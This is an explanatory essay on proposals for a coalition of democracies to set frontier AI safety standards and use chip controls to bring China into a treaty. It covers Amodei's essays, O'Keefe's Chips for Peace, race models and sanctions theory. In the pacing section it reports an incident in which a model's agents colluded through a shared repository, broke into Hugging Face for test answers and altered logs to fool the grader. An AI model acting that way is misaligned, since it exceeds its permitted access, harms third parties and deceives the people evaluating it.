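# A coalition of democracies for AI safety standards, and its leverage over an international treaty

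## What the coalition is meant to do, and what makes a state join

A coalition of democracies for AI safety is a proposed group of democratic states that would agree common rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, and act together towards states outside the group. A safety standard here is a stated requirement on how a developer tests, secures, trains or releases a frontier model. In most versions of the idea, the members would also use their combined hold over chips, markets and models to bring other countries, above all China, into a treaty.

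The most prominent current version of the coalition proposal comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, whose essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) develops what he had earlier called an "entente". Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), named after Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" address, set out a similar bargain. Other proposals start instead from a joint US-Chinese agreement, or from an American threat to China's trade. All of them need to explain why it is not enough for a country to regulate its own developers, and what would make an unwilling government sign a treaty.

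### Why one country's rules fall short

A country that adopts safety rules spends time and money on them, while everyone benefits from much of the protection. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), countries gain when others restrict dangerous AI, but would rather keep their own advantages. Economists call this free riding. Competition for business makes the problem worse. O'Keefe thinks governments may loosen their laws to attract capital and talent, in which case a strict country could lose its developers to a lax one and still face the risk.

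Racing is a separate problem, and it can arise even between states that take the danger seriously. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that building very advanced AI is faster and easier without regard for safety. A government that cares most about being first therefore has a reason to cut testing, and its rival has a reason to do the same. The article warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of their own systems if the alternative were falling behind.

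Jordan Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, points out that a biological weapon designed with a frontier model's help threatens people whatever their government's political alignment, and that a loss of control over AI would harm members and non-members alike. Ryan means this as an objection to Amodei, since a closed group can regulate perfectly at home and still suffer from an accident abroad. This shared risk is also the main reason for such a group to want outsiders to join.

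Competing AI developers will not necessarily race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose a speed of development, from a full stop to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Each firm earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's does. Once the stronger firm's capability passes the level that safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, the only equilibrium is a race, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. When the risk is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, in which the firms slow their capability gains so that safety work can keep up. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

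An agreement could achieve the most with the least effort in that middle band, because it would only have to shift expectations. In the model, faster safety research widens the range in which pacing holds, but even very fast research does not remove the racing equilibrium. Pacing is also harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest capabilities before deploying them, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh wrote the model for companies and only suggest that it might carry over to the United States and China.

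*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each decide whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, defined as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure drawn from expert surveys, and the damage falls on both states. The result depends on how bad the two governments think a catastrophe would be, how far apart they are, and how much the winner gains. If the feared damage is large enough, both pause. If it is small, and especially if the two are nearly level, both race. The paper also describes two outcomes between these extremes. In the one it calls Trust, both states would prefer a joint pause but each fears pausing alone. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

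In Trust, a coalition would only have to reassure each side that the other is keeping the deal, which requires a way to verify it. In Subversion, reassurance doesn't help, because the laggard wants to race even when it is certain the leader has stopped. The coalition would have to change what the laggard stands to gain or lose.

In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simulated race were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind, and they also reacted to their opponent's last move. Players in a game are very different from governments, but the finding raises a concern about any plan whose first effect is to push a rival further behind.

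### From shared standards to an open treaty

The proposals differ in emphasis, but the same three steps recur. The founding members agree on shared standards, begin to treat one another differently from outsiders, and offer outsiders a treaty.

Amodei argues that coordination would make safety rules more effective and less burdensome, since companies could comply with compatible requirements in every member state. He would also have members share chips and chipmaking machines freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Under O'Keefe's proposal, a state that broke the rules would risk expulsion, and with it the loss of frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe would admit most states willing to accept the package, while Amodei would start with like-minded democracies and then admit others that meet the standards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial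 Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, also calls its parties a "coalition" but would include the United States and China from the beginning, on the ground that no agreement is viable without both.

The members' leverage is their ability to change a state's choice by changing what it gains from joining or loses by staying out. Most of this leverage comes from hardware. Nicolas Miailhe, in *AI race needs a brake pedal* (The Korea Times, 2026), puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at about 5%. O'Keefe estimated in 2024 that the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. The United States would therefore have most of the coalition's computing power, though several allies hold choke points in manufacturing.

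### Four tools that writers often confuse

An inducement is a benefit that members offer for joining. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists a joint research laboratory and access to trade as possible inducements, and cites a finding that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. O'Keefe adds subsidised use of frontier models, reserved computing capacity and cash, but acknowledges that a state might leave the agreement and keep the chips or models it had received.

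Denying a target a dangerous input limits what it can do without requiring any concession from it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, describes a "strategy of control" that would keep cutting-edge AI technology from anyone outside a small club of US allies. Governments usually do this through export controls, which are legal limits on selling a technology or giving access to it abroad. The controls usually cover compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Denial can succeed without changing the target's mind, but it fails if the target finds a substitute.

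A threatened sanction, by contrast, comes with a demand. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Daniel Drezner, 1999) defines economic coercion as a threat or act to disrupt economic exchange with a country unless it gives in to a stated political demand. By that definition, a chip ban is a sanction if China could get it lifted by signing a treaty, and denial if it would stay in place whatever China did. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle trade unless China accepts a mutual slowdown.

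Threats of sanctions succeed more often than the well-known failures of sanctions suggest. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) argues that a government that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has reason to concede before they start, so studies of imposed sanctions alone miss most of the successes. Its statistics support this argument for disputes over economic or regulatory goals. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi 2014) later assembled 1,412 cases, of which 567 never went beyond a threat. Those 567 include threats that the sender quietly dropped as well as successes, and 672 of all the cases were pure trade disputes. An AI safety standard is formally a regulatory demand, but Beijing may well read it as a demand about military power, in which case the success of threats in economic and regulatory disputes is a poor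 guide.

Broad economic isolation cuts a state off from trade, technology or finance well beyond the goods that are themselves dangerous. Drezner's book opens with the best-known example, the United Nations sanctions on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Nearly every country cooperated, and the sanctions cost Iraq about half its pre-war national product, but it made concessions only when it also faced military threats. A year later the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel over settlement building. The government that refused a freeze lost the next election, and its successor agreed to one.

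The two cases do not isolate the effect of breadth, because Israel was an ally and Iraq an enemy, a difference central to Drezner's theory. He argues that a government that expects many more disputes with the sender fears that yielding now will weaken its bargaining position later, so adversaries concede less than allies under the same economic pressure. His theory predicts that sanctions between adversaries will often be costly to the sender and win few concessions. China is much closer to an adversary than to an ally.

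### Getting a signature and keeping a lead

The choice of tools serves two aims, getting a treaty signed and staying ahead in AI, which conflict more often than their advocates admit. Amodei pursues both. Ideally the whole world joins, but if it does not, in his view the coalition leaves democracies in the strongest position to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes. Anthropic's policy statement supports helping democracies "build and maintain a lead", partly through strict chip controls. President Trump put the competitive view more bluntly in September 2026, saying that there would be a winner and a loser and that "you're probably not going to have a second place" (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

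Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently second. If they are right, a chip ban that holds China back preserves the lead over it but undermines the treaty, at least if the treaty would freeze the gap. Shipping China chips as a reward would narrow the lead but make the treaty easier to reach.

A state's lead also affects its willingness to accept restraint. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) finds that a state may refuse to enter an AI treaty if it is far enough ahead, values victory highly and thinks catastrophe unlikely. Under plausible assumptions, though, even a state with an 80% chance of winning could do better inside the treaty, and the laggard could offer concessions to bring it in. A lead can also make restraint easier. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the temptation to sprint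 is strongest when the two sides are level, and a gap can let the frontrunner pause, though it may also tempt the laggard to try to overtake. A smaller prize for winning encourages restraint in their model without that side effect, which is an argument for sharing benefits with whoever comes second.

### The joining condition

A single inequality holds these pieces together. Let B be what membership is worth to a state, C the cost of complying, V the value of staying out, P the penalty for staying out, and p the chance that the coalition imposes the penalty. The state joins if

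B − C > V − p × P

Take an invented state for which membership is worth 60, compliance costs 50 and staying out is worth 40.

| Situation | Joining yields | Staying out yields | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 50, chance of 50% | 60 − 50 = 10 | 40 − 25 = 15 | Stays out |
| Penalty of 50, chance of 80% | 60 − 50 = 10 | 40 − 40 = 0 | Joins |
| Home-made substitutes cut the penalty to 20, chance still 80% | 60 − 50 = 10 | 40 − 16 = 24 | Stays out |
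| As above, but membership is worth 80 | 80 − 50 = 30 | 40 − 16 = 24 | Joins |

With the penalty at 50, the state is indifferent between joining and staying out when the chance of being penalized is 60%, so a coalition that looks slightly more determined can persuade it to join. If substitutes reduce the penalty, staying out would yield 20 against 10 for joining even if the penalty were certain, and no show of resolve would be enough. The coalition would have to make membership more valuable or compliance less burdensome. *Success of economic sanctions threats* similarly finds that threats work much better the more the sanctions would cost the target.

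A penalty for staying out gives a state a reason to join only if the penalty ends when the state joins. If its government expects the same treatment after signing, the penalty makes both choices equally worse and doesn't affect the decision, however painful it is. Permanent denial therefore gives a coalition no leverage over whether a state signs, even if it helps the coalition keep its lead.

Free riding enters through V, because an outsider enjoys some of the safety that members provide. Each new member can therefore make staying out more attractive to the remaining outsiders. Economists who study environmental treaties have long worked on this problem, because no world government can force a country to join one. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) sets out the two tests they apply. An agreement is internally stable if no member does better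 by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider does better by joining. A coalition that wants China as a member must first make China better off joining, and then ensure that no member, including China, does better by leaving. One-time benefits at signing help with the first task but do little for the second. These models usually treat the members as a single player maximising their joint welfare, which is an optimistic assumption for allies whose companies compete to sell chips and machines.

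The inequality leaves out pride, distrust and the fear of being cheated. A government may reject a deal it would benefit from because it had no part in writing it. Ryan makes a similar complaint, that a coalition's rules will lack legitimacy with those who must obey them. The government may also doubt that the promised chips will arrive, or suspect the other side of racing in secret. All of these factors matter in the cases of the chip controls on China and the nuclear sanctions on Iran and North Korea.

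## Amodei's coalition of democracies, 2024 to 2026

Amodei has proposed a coalition of democracies in several essays, but its purpose has changed. In 2024 he wanted democracies to build such a lead in AI that their adversaries would give up competing. By September 2026 he wanted democracies to slow down and persuade China to do the same, while keeping their lead.

### The entente of 2024

The idea first appears in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about AI's potential benefits in medicine and economic development. Amodei saw no strong reason to expect AI to benefit democracy by default, so he thought democracies would have to secure that outcome. He called his plan an "entente strategy" and, in a footnote, credited the name to a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US military.

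Under the plan, democracies would secure their supply of chips, scale up their AI quickly, and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The resulting advantage might be only temporary, but it would give them both a stick, military superiority, and a carrot, a share in AI's benefits for countries that supported the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. As more countries accepted, the worst adversaries would become isolated. Eventually they would do better to stop competing with the democracies in exchange for the benefits of AI, which would also let them avoid fighting a stronger opponent.

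In this bargain, the joining state promises political support and the rival promises to stop competing, but there is no safety standard. China would have to accept lasting military inferiority to comply, so either the benefits or the penalties would have to be enormous to persuade it.

The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, attacked the plan soon afterwards in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He calls it fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's geopolitical preferences. His main premise is that developers are closer to building artificial general intelligence, AI that matches humans at nearly all mental work, than to knowing how to control it. He argues that if nobody can control the finished system, both sides lose as soon as either one builds it, whereas the winner of an ordinary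 arms race ends up better off than the loser. An entente that scales up quickly would only make both sides lose sooner. He wants the United States and China each to impose safety standards on their own developers, out of self-interest, and then press other countries to follow.

The disagreement is about whether a careful developer could keep control of its AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Amodei explains neither why he believes this nor how he would find out that he was wrong. Still, Tegmark's conclusion requires the strong premise that care makes almost no difference to the outcome. If a developer with time to spare has much better odds than one in a hurry, it matters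 who is ahead and by how much. Amodei relies on this idea in his later essays, although he also concedes to Tegmark that AI capabilities may be advancing faster than the ability to control them.

### The coalition of June 2026

Anthropic continued to treat democracies' lead in AI as the main international goal. In its statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, it put the need for democracies to stay ahead first among the topics it wanted at the next summit. Sixteen months later, Amodei set out a fuller programme for the coalition in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argues that governments should stop thinking of AI as just another technology to export, and suggests that a country three years behind in AI could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

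His first element is sharing chips and chipmaking equipment within the coalition and denying them to others. Amodei credits American export controls with much of the US lead, wants allies to adopt similar ones, and endorses two bills in Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a start. He is less clear about who would be cut off. In one sentence the coalition denies the supply chain to "those outside it", and in another only to "adversaries". The difference is large for countries such as Brazil and Indonesia, which might hesitate to join but are not adversaries. Under the first reading, they would lose access to chips if they stayed neutral.

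The second element is common rules on risk, which would extend Amodei's domestic proposals to other countries. Independent evaluators would have to test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Governments could block a model that failed. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's accompanying framework would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Those developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days. Amodei also proposes that countries' police and intelligence services cooperate against threats such as terrorists who use AI to build biological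 weapons.

Members would also spread AI's economic benefits among themselves through trade and regulatory policy. Amodei gives the example of medicine, where common approval rules could get AI-enabled drugs tested and approved faster. He also mentions bringing benefits to developing countries. Members would cooperate economically if AI destroys jobs, since an employment crisis in one country can spread to others.

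Mutual defence would commit members to much more than any safety rule. They would protect one another with AI and against their adversaries' AI. They would also share intelligence and jointly make sure they had enough cyberdefences, AI-powered drones, automated factories and classified computing power.

Finally, members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei wants for the United States. He would subject autonomous weapons to oversight by courts and legislatures and ban their use inside the country. He would also stop agencies from buying bulk data to get around privacy law, and give anyone facing government action access to AI as capable as the government's.

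Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. Amodei doesn't say who would judge whether a state beyond the founding democracies met the standards for joining, or how the coalition would expel a member that stopped meeting them.

These elements do not all suit the same members. China could test its models for biological risks without changing how it is governed, but rejecting AI-powered repression would require it to dismantle part of the Communist Party's surveillance system. It is also hard to imagine Washington sharing classified computing power with Beijing. Each addition makes the coalition more useful to democracies but makes compliance harder for China, the outsider whose membership would do most for safety. A non-democracy that already depends on American protection, such as a Gulf monarchy, would find the package much easier to accept.

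Ryan's complaint about legitimacy applies to any closed group, and he also doubts that such a group could verify much. Inspectors need access to the places where the risks are, but a coalition of democracies would mainly inspect laboratories it already trusts. He contrasts the coalition with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends. He would start with a United Nations process on verifying frontier AI, give the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central part in setting standards, and let a body with broader legitimacy than any one coalition certify or restrict the most dangerous systems.

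The historical record only partly supports Ryan. As he acknowledges, negotiators spent a decade on an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, which had very broad membership, before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. He takes this as a reason to start early, but it is also evidence that inviting everyone does not make inspection acceptable to the most powerful state involved. The nuclear treaty began without France and China, which did not join until 1992. However, both main rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, were in it from the start, while Amodei's coalition would begin with only one of today's two main rivals.

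### From winning to pacing

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for pacing across the whole industry. The first of his two reasons for changing his mind is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which he says has made progress drastically faster since about the summer.

The second is an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could exploit software weaknesses. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* (2026), the model's agents began to communicate through a shared software repository and together broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they expected to find answers to the test. They then altered their activity records to fool the automated grader. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a more capable and equally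 misaligned group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. In the first, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that the evaluators could check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, during training as well as before release. He uses bank supervision as a precedent. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.

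The second step, "democratic coordination", changes the coalition's members from states, as in June, to frontier companies in democratic countries. These companies, nearly all of them American, would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law may forbid rivals to agree on such limits, so they would need help from governments. Their agreement would depend far more on Washington's permission than on an alliance, although allies would still matter for chips and chipmaking equipment.

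In the third step, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Aditya Sinha's column in The New Indian Express describes four ascending levels of agreement, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* gives most of the details. The first level is a ban on AI assistance with biological weapons. The second is required testing of powerful models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. The third is an agreed "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and the fourth is a full pause, which Amodei thinks is unlikely because it would be so difficult to verify. He had already told Good Morning America (2026) in June that a pause would have to include geopolitical adversaries and be verifiable, that he did not trust China to keep one, and that "we should be willing to at least try".

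This ladder requires much less of Beijing than the June coalition did. China would not have to become a member, help defend anyone or change its political system, and it could agree to the first level and stop there. But the higher levels depend on checks that nobody has yet built. Amodei's model for the speed limit is the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the Cold War. Sinha objects that those talks capped missiles, which satellites can count, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

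Part 2, published on November 30, is mainly about American legislation. Among other things, Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. He also restates the third step as American coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". During a state visit in September, the White House and Beijing agreed to establish a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. He still rejects stopping or pausing development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

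According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei wants to act against China by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off remote access from China to data centres abroad, and protecting secret training methods and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He also wants tougher action against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Amodei backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills for these purposes, according to Mowshowitz.

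### Slowing down without losing the lead

Amodei thinks the two aims support each other. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as saying that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to pace development. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises the rule: democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects.

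That rule allows little extra time. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. Yet Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports from Part 2 that he puts American laboratories' lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months. At best, the present lead would give him one year, the low end of what he wants.

Export controls could increase the time gained by slowing down. Suppose, hypothetically, that the United States is nine months ahead and halves its speed, while China advances at the old American speed. China draws level after 18 months. In that time American laboratories make the progress they would have made in nine months at full speed, so the slowdown gains nine months. A gentler slowdown would last longer but gain the same nine months. If controls held China to 80% of the old American speed, with the United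 States still at half speed, China would need 30 months to draw level and the time gained would rise to 15 months.

Within the democracies, the two aims are therefore compatible. A bigger lead allows a longer slowdown, and anything that slows China increases the lead. The democracies may have more time to slow down than calculated here, because China's speed depends partly on learning from American models. Mowshowitz doubts that Chinese developers would push the frontier much further by themselves, and he thinks the American position is stronger than Amodei does.

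Anthropic's first steps use up little of this time. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop. A single company has less room to slow down than the democracies would have together, because it risks losing its place to American rivals a few months behind it. That explains why Anthropic's delays are short, but it doesn't show that they are long enough.

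The aims conflict when China has to agree to something. Neither a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons nor tests before release would change which country leads in AI, so both sides could accept them while American chip controls continued. But a speed limit on AI self-improvement could keep China in second place. According to The Indian Express, Amodei thinks that widening the American lead over the next three to five years would create more room for both sides to negotiate limits later. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* likewise expects a longer lead to provide more time and increase American leverage in negotiations.

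A lead gives a country leverage only if it is willing to trade some of that lead away. "Holding the line" on export controls during the talks, as Amodei proposes, leaves China no prospect of relief in return for signing. He could answer that the controls protect the slowdown and that shared danger will persuade China to negotiate. In that case the leverage comes from China's fear of catastrophe and depends little on the size of the American lead.

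Sinha uses the model by Roussel and colleagues to reach a similar conclusion in The New Indian Express. He places Amodei's plan in Subversion, the outcome in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. He says this ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, not when its chip supply is cut. He counts three paragraphs on chips in Amodei's essay and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. This is a little hard on Amodei, since a wide gap is one of the things that can let the leader pause in the same model. Chip controls may therefore make the second step possible without helping with the third.

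Amodei thinks a dangerous swarm of agents could exist within six to 12 months, but the wider lead that is supposed to make room for negotiation would take three to five years to build. If both estimates are right, only the narrow agreements, which do not depend on widening the lead, could be reached in time to help.

China might also see the period that Amodei regards as breathing room as its last chance to act. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that if Beijing believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable. The evidence for this is a scenario, not a record of Chinese decisions. But the danger grows with the size of the lead that the United States seems about to gain, so it counts most against Amodei's 2024 version of the coalition. AI Frontiers' *America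 First Meets Safety First* argues that a world where only the United States has very advanced AI is unattainable, and that chip controls only delay China in developing it. Amodei can accept much of this, because he has said since 2024 that a temporary advantage would be enough. But the coalition has to get whatever it wants from China before that advantage runs out.

### Support from rivals, and the charge of a cartel

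The heads of competing laboratories responded within two days. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace progress and promised to admit independent evaluators with employee-like access, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. None of the three named a rate of progress he would accept, so their support committed them to nothing beyond Altman's promise.

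Critics suspected a commercial motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should police itself. The American Conservative predicts a cartel in which costly rules drive out newcomers that have less money than the incumbents. Sinha argues that rules requiring a given certificate for models with a given capability tend to preserve the ranking of companies on the day the rules take effect.

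Amodei agrees with part of this. In Part 2 he writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he wants binding law for all of them. The thresholds in Anthropic's June framework would also exempt a young company until it had large revenues or a very large research budget. As Sinha acknowledges, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026, which would be unlikely if the company had captured its regulators. These replies address the concern about start-ups fairly well. They are weaker against the concern that regulation would fix the current order among the leaders, because any limit on the rate of progress protects whoever is ahead when it begins.

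The same objection applies between countries. Sinha notes that India is in third place, and that every measure the essay proposes for slowing China would also slow anyone else. India could escape the chip restrictions by joining the coalition, but it would still have to accept a limit on progress that suits the leading country. Ryan observes that the June essay mentions the developing world only once, as a recipient of benefits. To include such countries as more than customers, a coalition would have to offer them a say in setting the limit.

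### Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected the slowdown. Within three days of the essay, he had called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said in Ireland. On September 8, four days before Amodei published the essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had ruled out a pause, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as quoted by the Center for American Progress.

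The administration nevertheless adopted pieces of the plan. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the technology companies signed in September, recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators, and the hotline with China is a small instance of the third step. The administration seems less open to binding limits. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects the Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, to try to pass AI legislation but find little support from the White House.

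The state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, said the plan would use "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" to curb Chinese AI, preserve American dominance and exclude China from global AI governance. The accusation of exclusion fits the June coalition better than the September plan, which includes direct negotiation with China. Amodei does openly want technological barriers, though he would defend them as the way to slow down safely.

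Some sympathetic readers thought Amodei's language made the negotiation harder. He had written that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci argues that China is unlikely to negotiate if it is described this way. He cites a study which found that negative portrayals of an adversary make the public more resistant to cooperating with it against common threats, though he concedes that the study did not examine political leaders. He doesn't dispute the case for export controls, but he would have Amodei keep them in the background and start from what both countries stand to lose.

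Events since then suggest the labels matter less than Falcucci fears, at least for modest agreements. Amodei presented the "grave danger" line as agreement with Bessent, whom Washington had chosen to lead its delegation in planned AI talks with China. Later that month the two governments agreed on the hotline anyway. But a hotline does not require either side to slow down, open its laboratories or give up any chips, so the agreement is weak evidence of whether China would accept a limit on the speed of AI development from a country that was still trying to widen its lead.

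## Chips for Peace: access to chips in return for safety rules

Amodei would keep the best chips from China regardless of any agreement it signs. In July 2024, Cullen O'Keefe, a legal researcher who had worked at OpenAI, proposed that the United States and its allies instead sell chips only to states that regulate AI. *Chips for Peace* would give states outside the coalition a reason to change their laws.

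### Three commitments

Members would first regulate frontier AI within their own borders. O'Keefe wants the rules to cover only risks of global catastrophe, such as people using AI to engineer pathogens or losing control of AI agents. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities before release. Each country could decide for itself how to treat models without such capabilities. For many models that do have them, he expects basic technical safeguards and ordinary law enforcement to be enough. Governments would find the developers by monitoring which companies use the most cloud computing.

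Second, the states that gain most from AI would have to share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South, partly out of fairness and partly to compensate for the burden of regulation. O'Keefe would let the recipients lead in deciding what form the benefits take.

The third commitment is to stop non-members from undercutting the other two with lax rules or dangerous systems of their own. Members would protect model weights from theft and coordinate export controls, which could expand from chips and chipmaking machines to large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models. O'Keefe thinks the arrangement might at first resemble COCOM, the committee Western allies used to coordinate export controls during the Cold War.

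A central organisation would publish the standards, and each member would write them into its own law. O'Keefe doubts that governments would let an international body regulate their AI companies directly. The organisation's experts and other members would check each member's compliance, and powerful members would also use their intelligence services. The threat of expulsion would give members some reason to comply.

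### Where the comparison with uranium breaks down

Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" address led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, which promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects it. About a decade later, the Non-Proliferation Treaty added the rule that O'Keefe's plan most resembles. The rule restricts members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not comply with the agency's safeguards (Belfield 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*).

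In O'Keefe's version, chips take the place of highly enriched uranium as the scarce input that members control. Chips may be easier to control. Belfield notes that each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of dual-use goods has between six and 59 manufacturers, while one to three companies dominate many steps in the AI supply chain.

O'Keefe concedes that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Most countries lose little by going without the uranium, but a country without AI chips would lose the medical, commercial and scientific uses of AI. That makes refusal more painful and moves the policy closer to economic isolation. Belfield would restrict only the most advanced AI chips, which he and his co-authors estimated at fewer than one in 400,000 chips. Restricting so few could still do a lot of damage, though, because a small number of those chips can serve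 a whole economy.

Chips also age much faster than uranium. Belfield sees this as an advantage, because a state that loses access cannot stay at the frontier for long with stockpiled chips. But the state can keep the models it already has, copy them freely, and run them with far less computing power than it took to train them.

The nuclear precedent also shows that a recipient can misuse what it receives. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. According to Belfield, governments did not agree on a model for the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections until 13 years after its founding. A similar delay would be long for AI, since companies now release new frontier models within months of one another.

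### Certifying countries instead of companies

A year before O'Keefe's essay, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) worked out in more detail how to enforce a similar scheme. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions. Its standards would cover all AI except what states build for sensitive purposes such as military and intelligence work.

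The proposal's main model is civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground aircraft, but the US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it finds that the country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. China and the European Union have related rules.

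To earn an AI certificate, a country would need suitable laws and a regulator able to enforce them. Trager and colleagues sketch separate licences for models trained with more than 10^24 computing operations, companies that train large models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. They expected the thresholds to change, and Anthropic's framework of June 2026 starts at 10^25 operations. National regulators would inspect the companies, so that fewer technical secrets reached the international body. Some states are believed to have used the nuclear agency to learn such secrets.

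If the auditors found that a country had passed the right law but had nobody competent to enforce it, they would withhold the certificate, and the organisation could help the country fix the problem. After a 2016 aviation audit of Kyrgyzstan, for example, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to give training.

If the country still fails, the other members would penalize it through their trade laws. They would stop importing products that contain AI from the uncertified country, even when a company elsewhere made the finished product. A foreign manufacturer that used the country's software would have to replace it or lose customers in member states. Members could also stop exporting chips, models and other inputs to the country. Its AI companies would lose foreign sales immediately and fall further behind as their chips aged. To regain access, the country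 would have to repair its regulator and pass a new audit.

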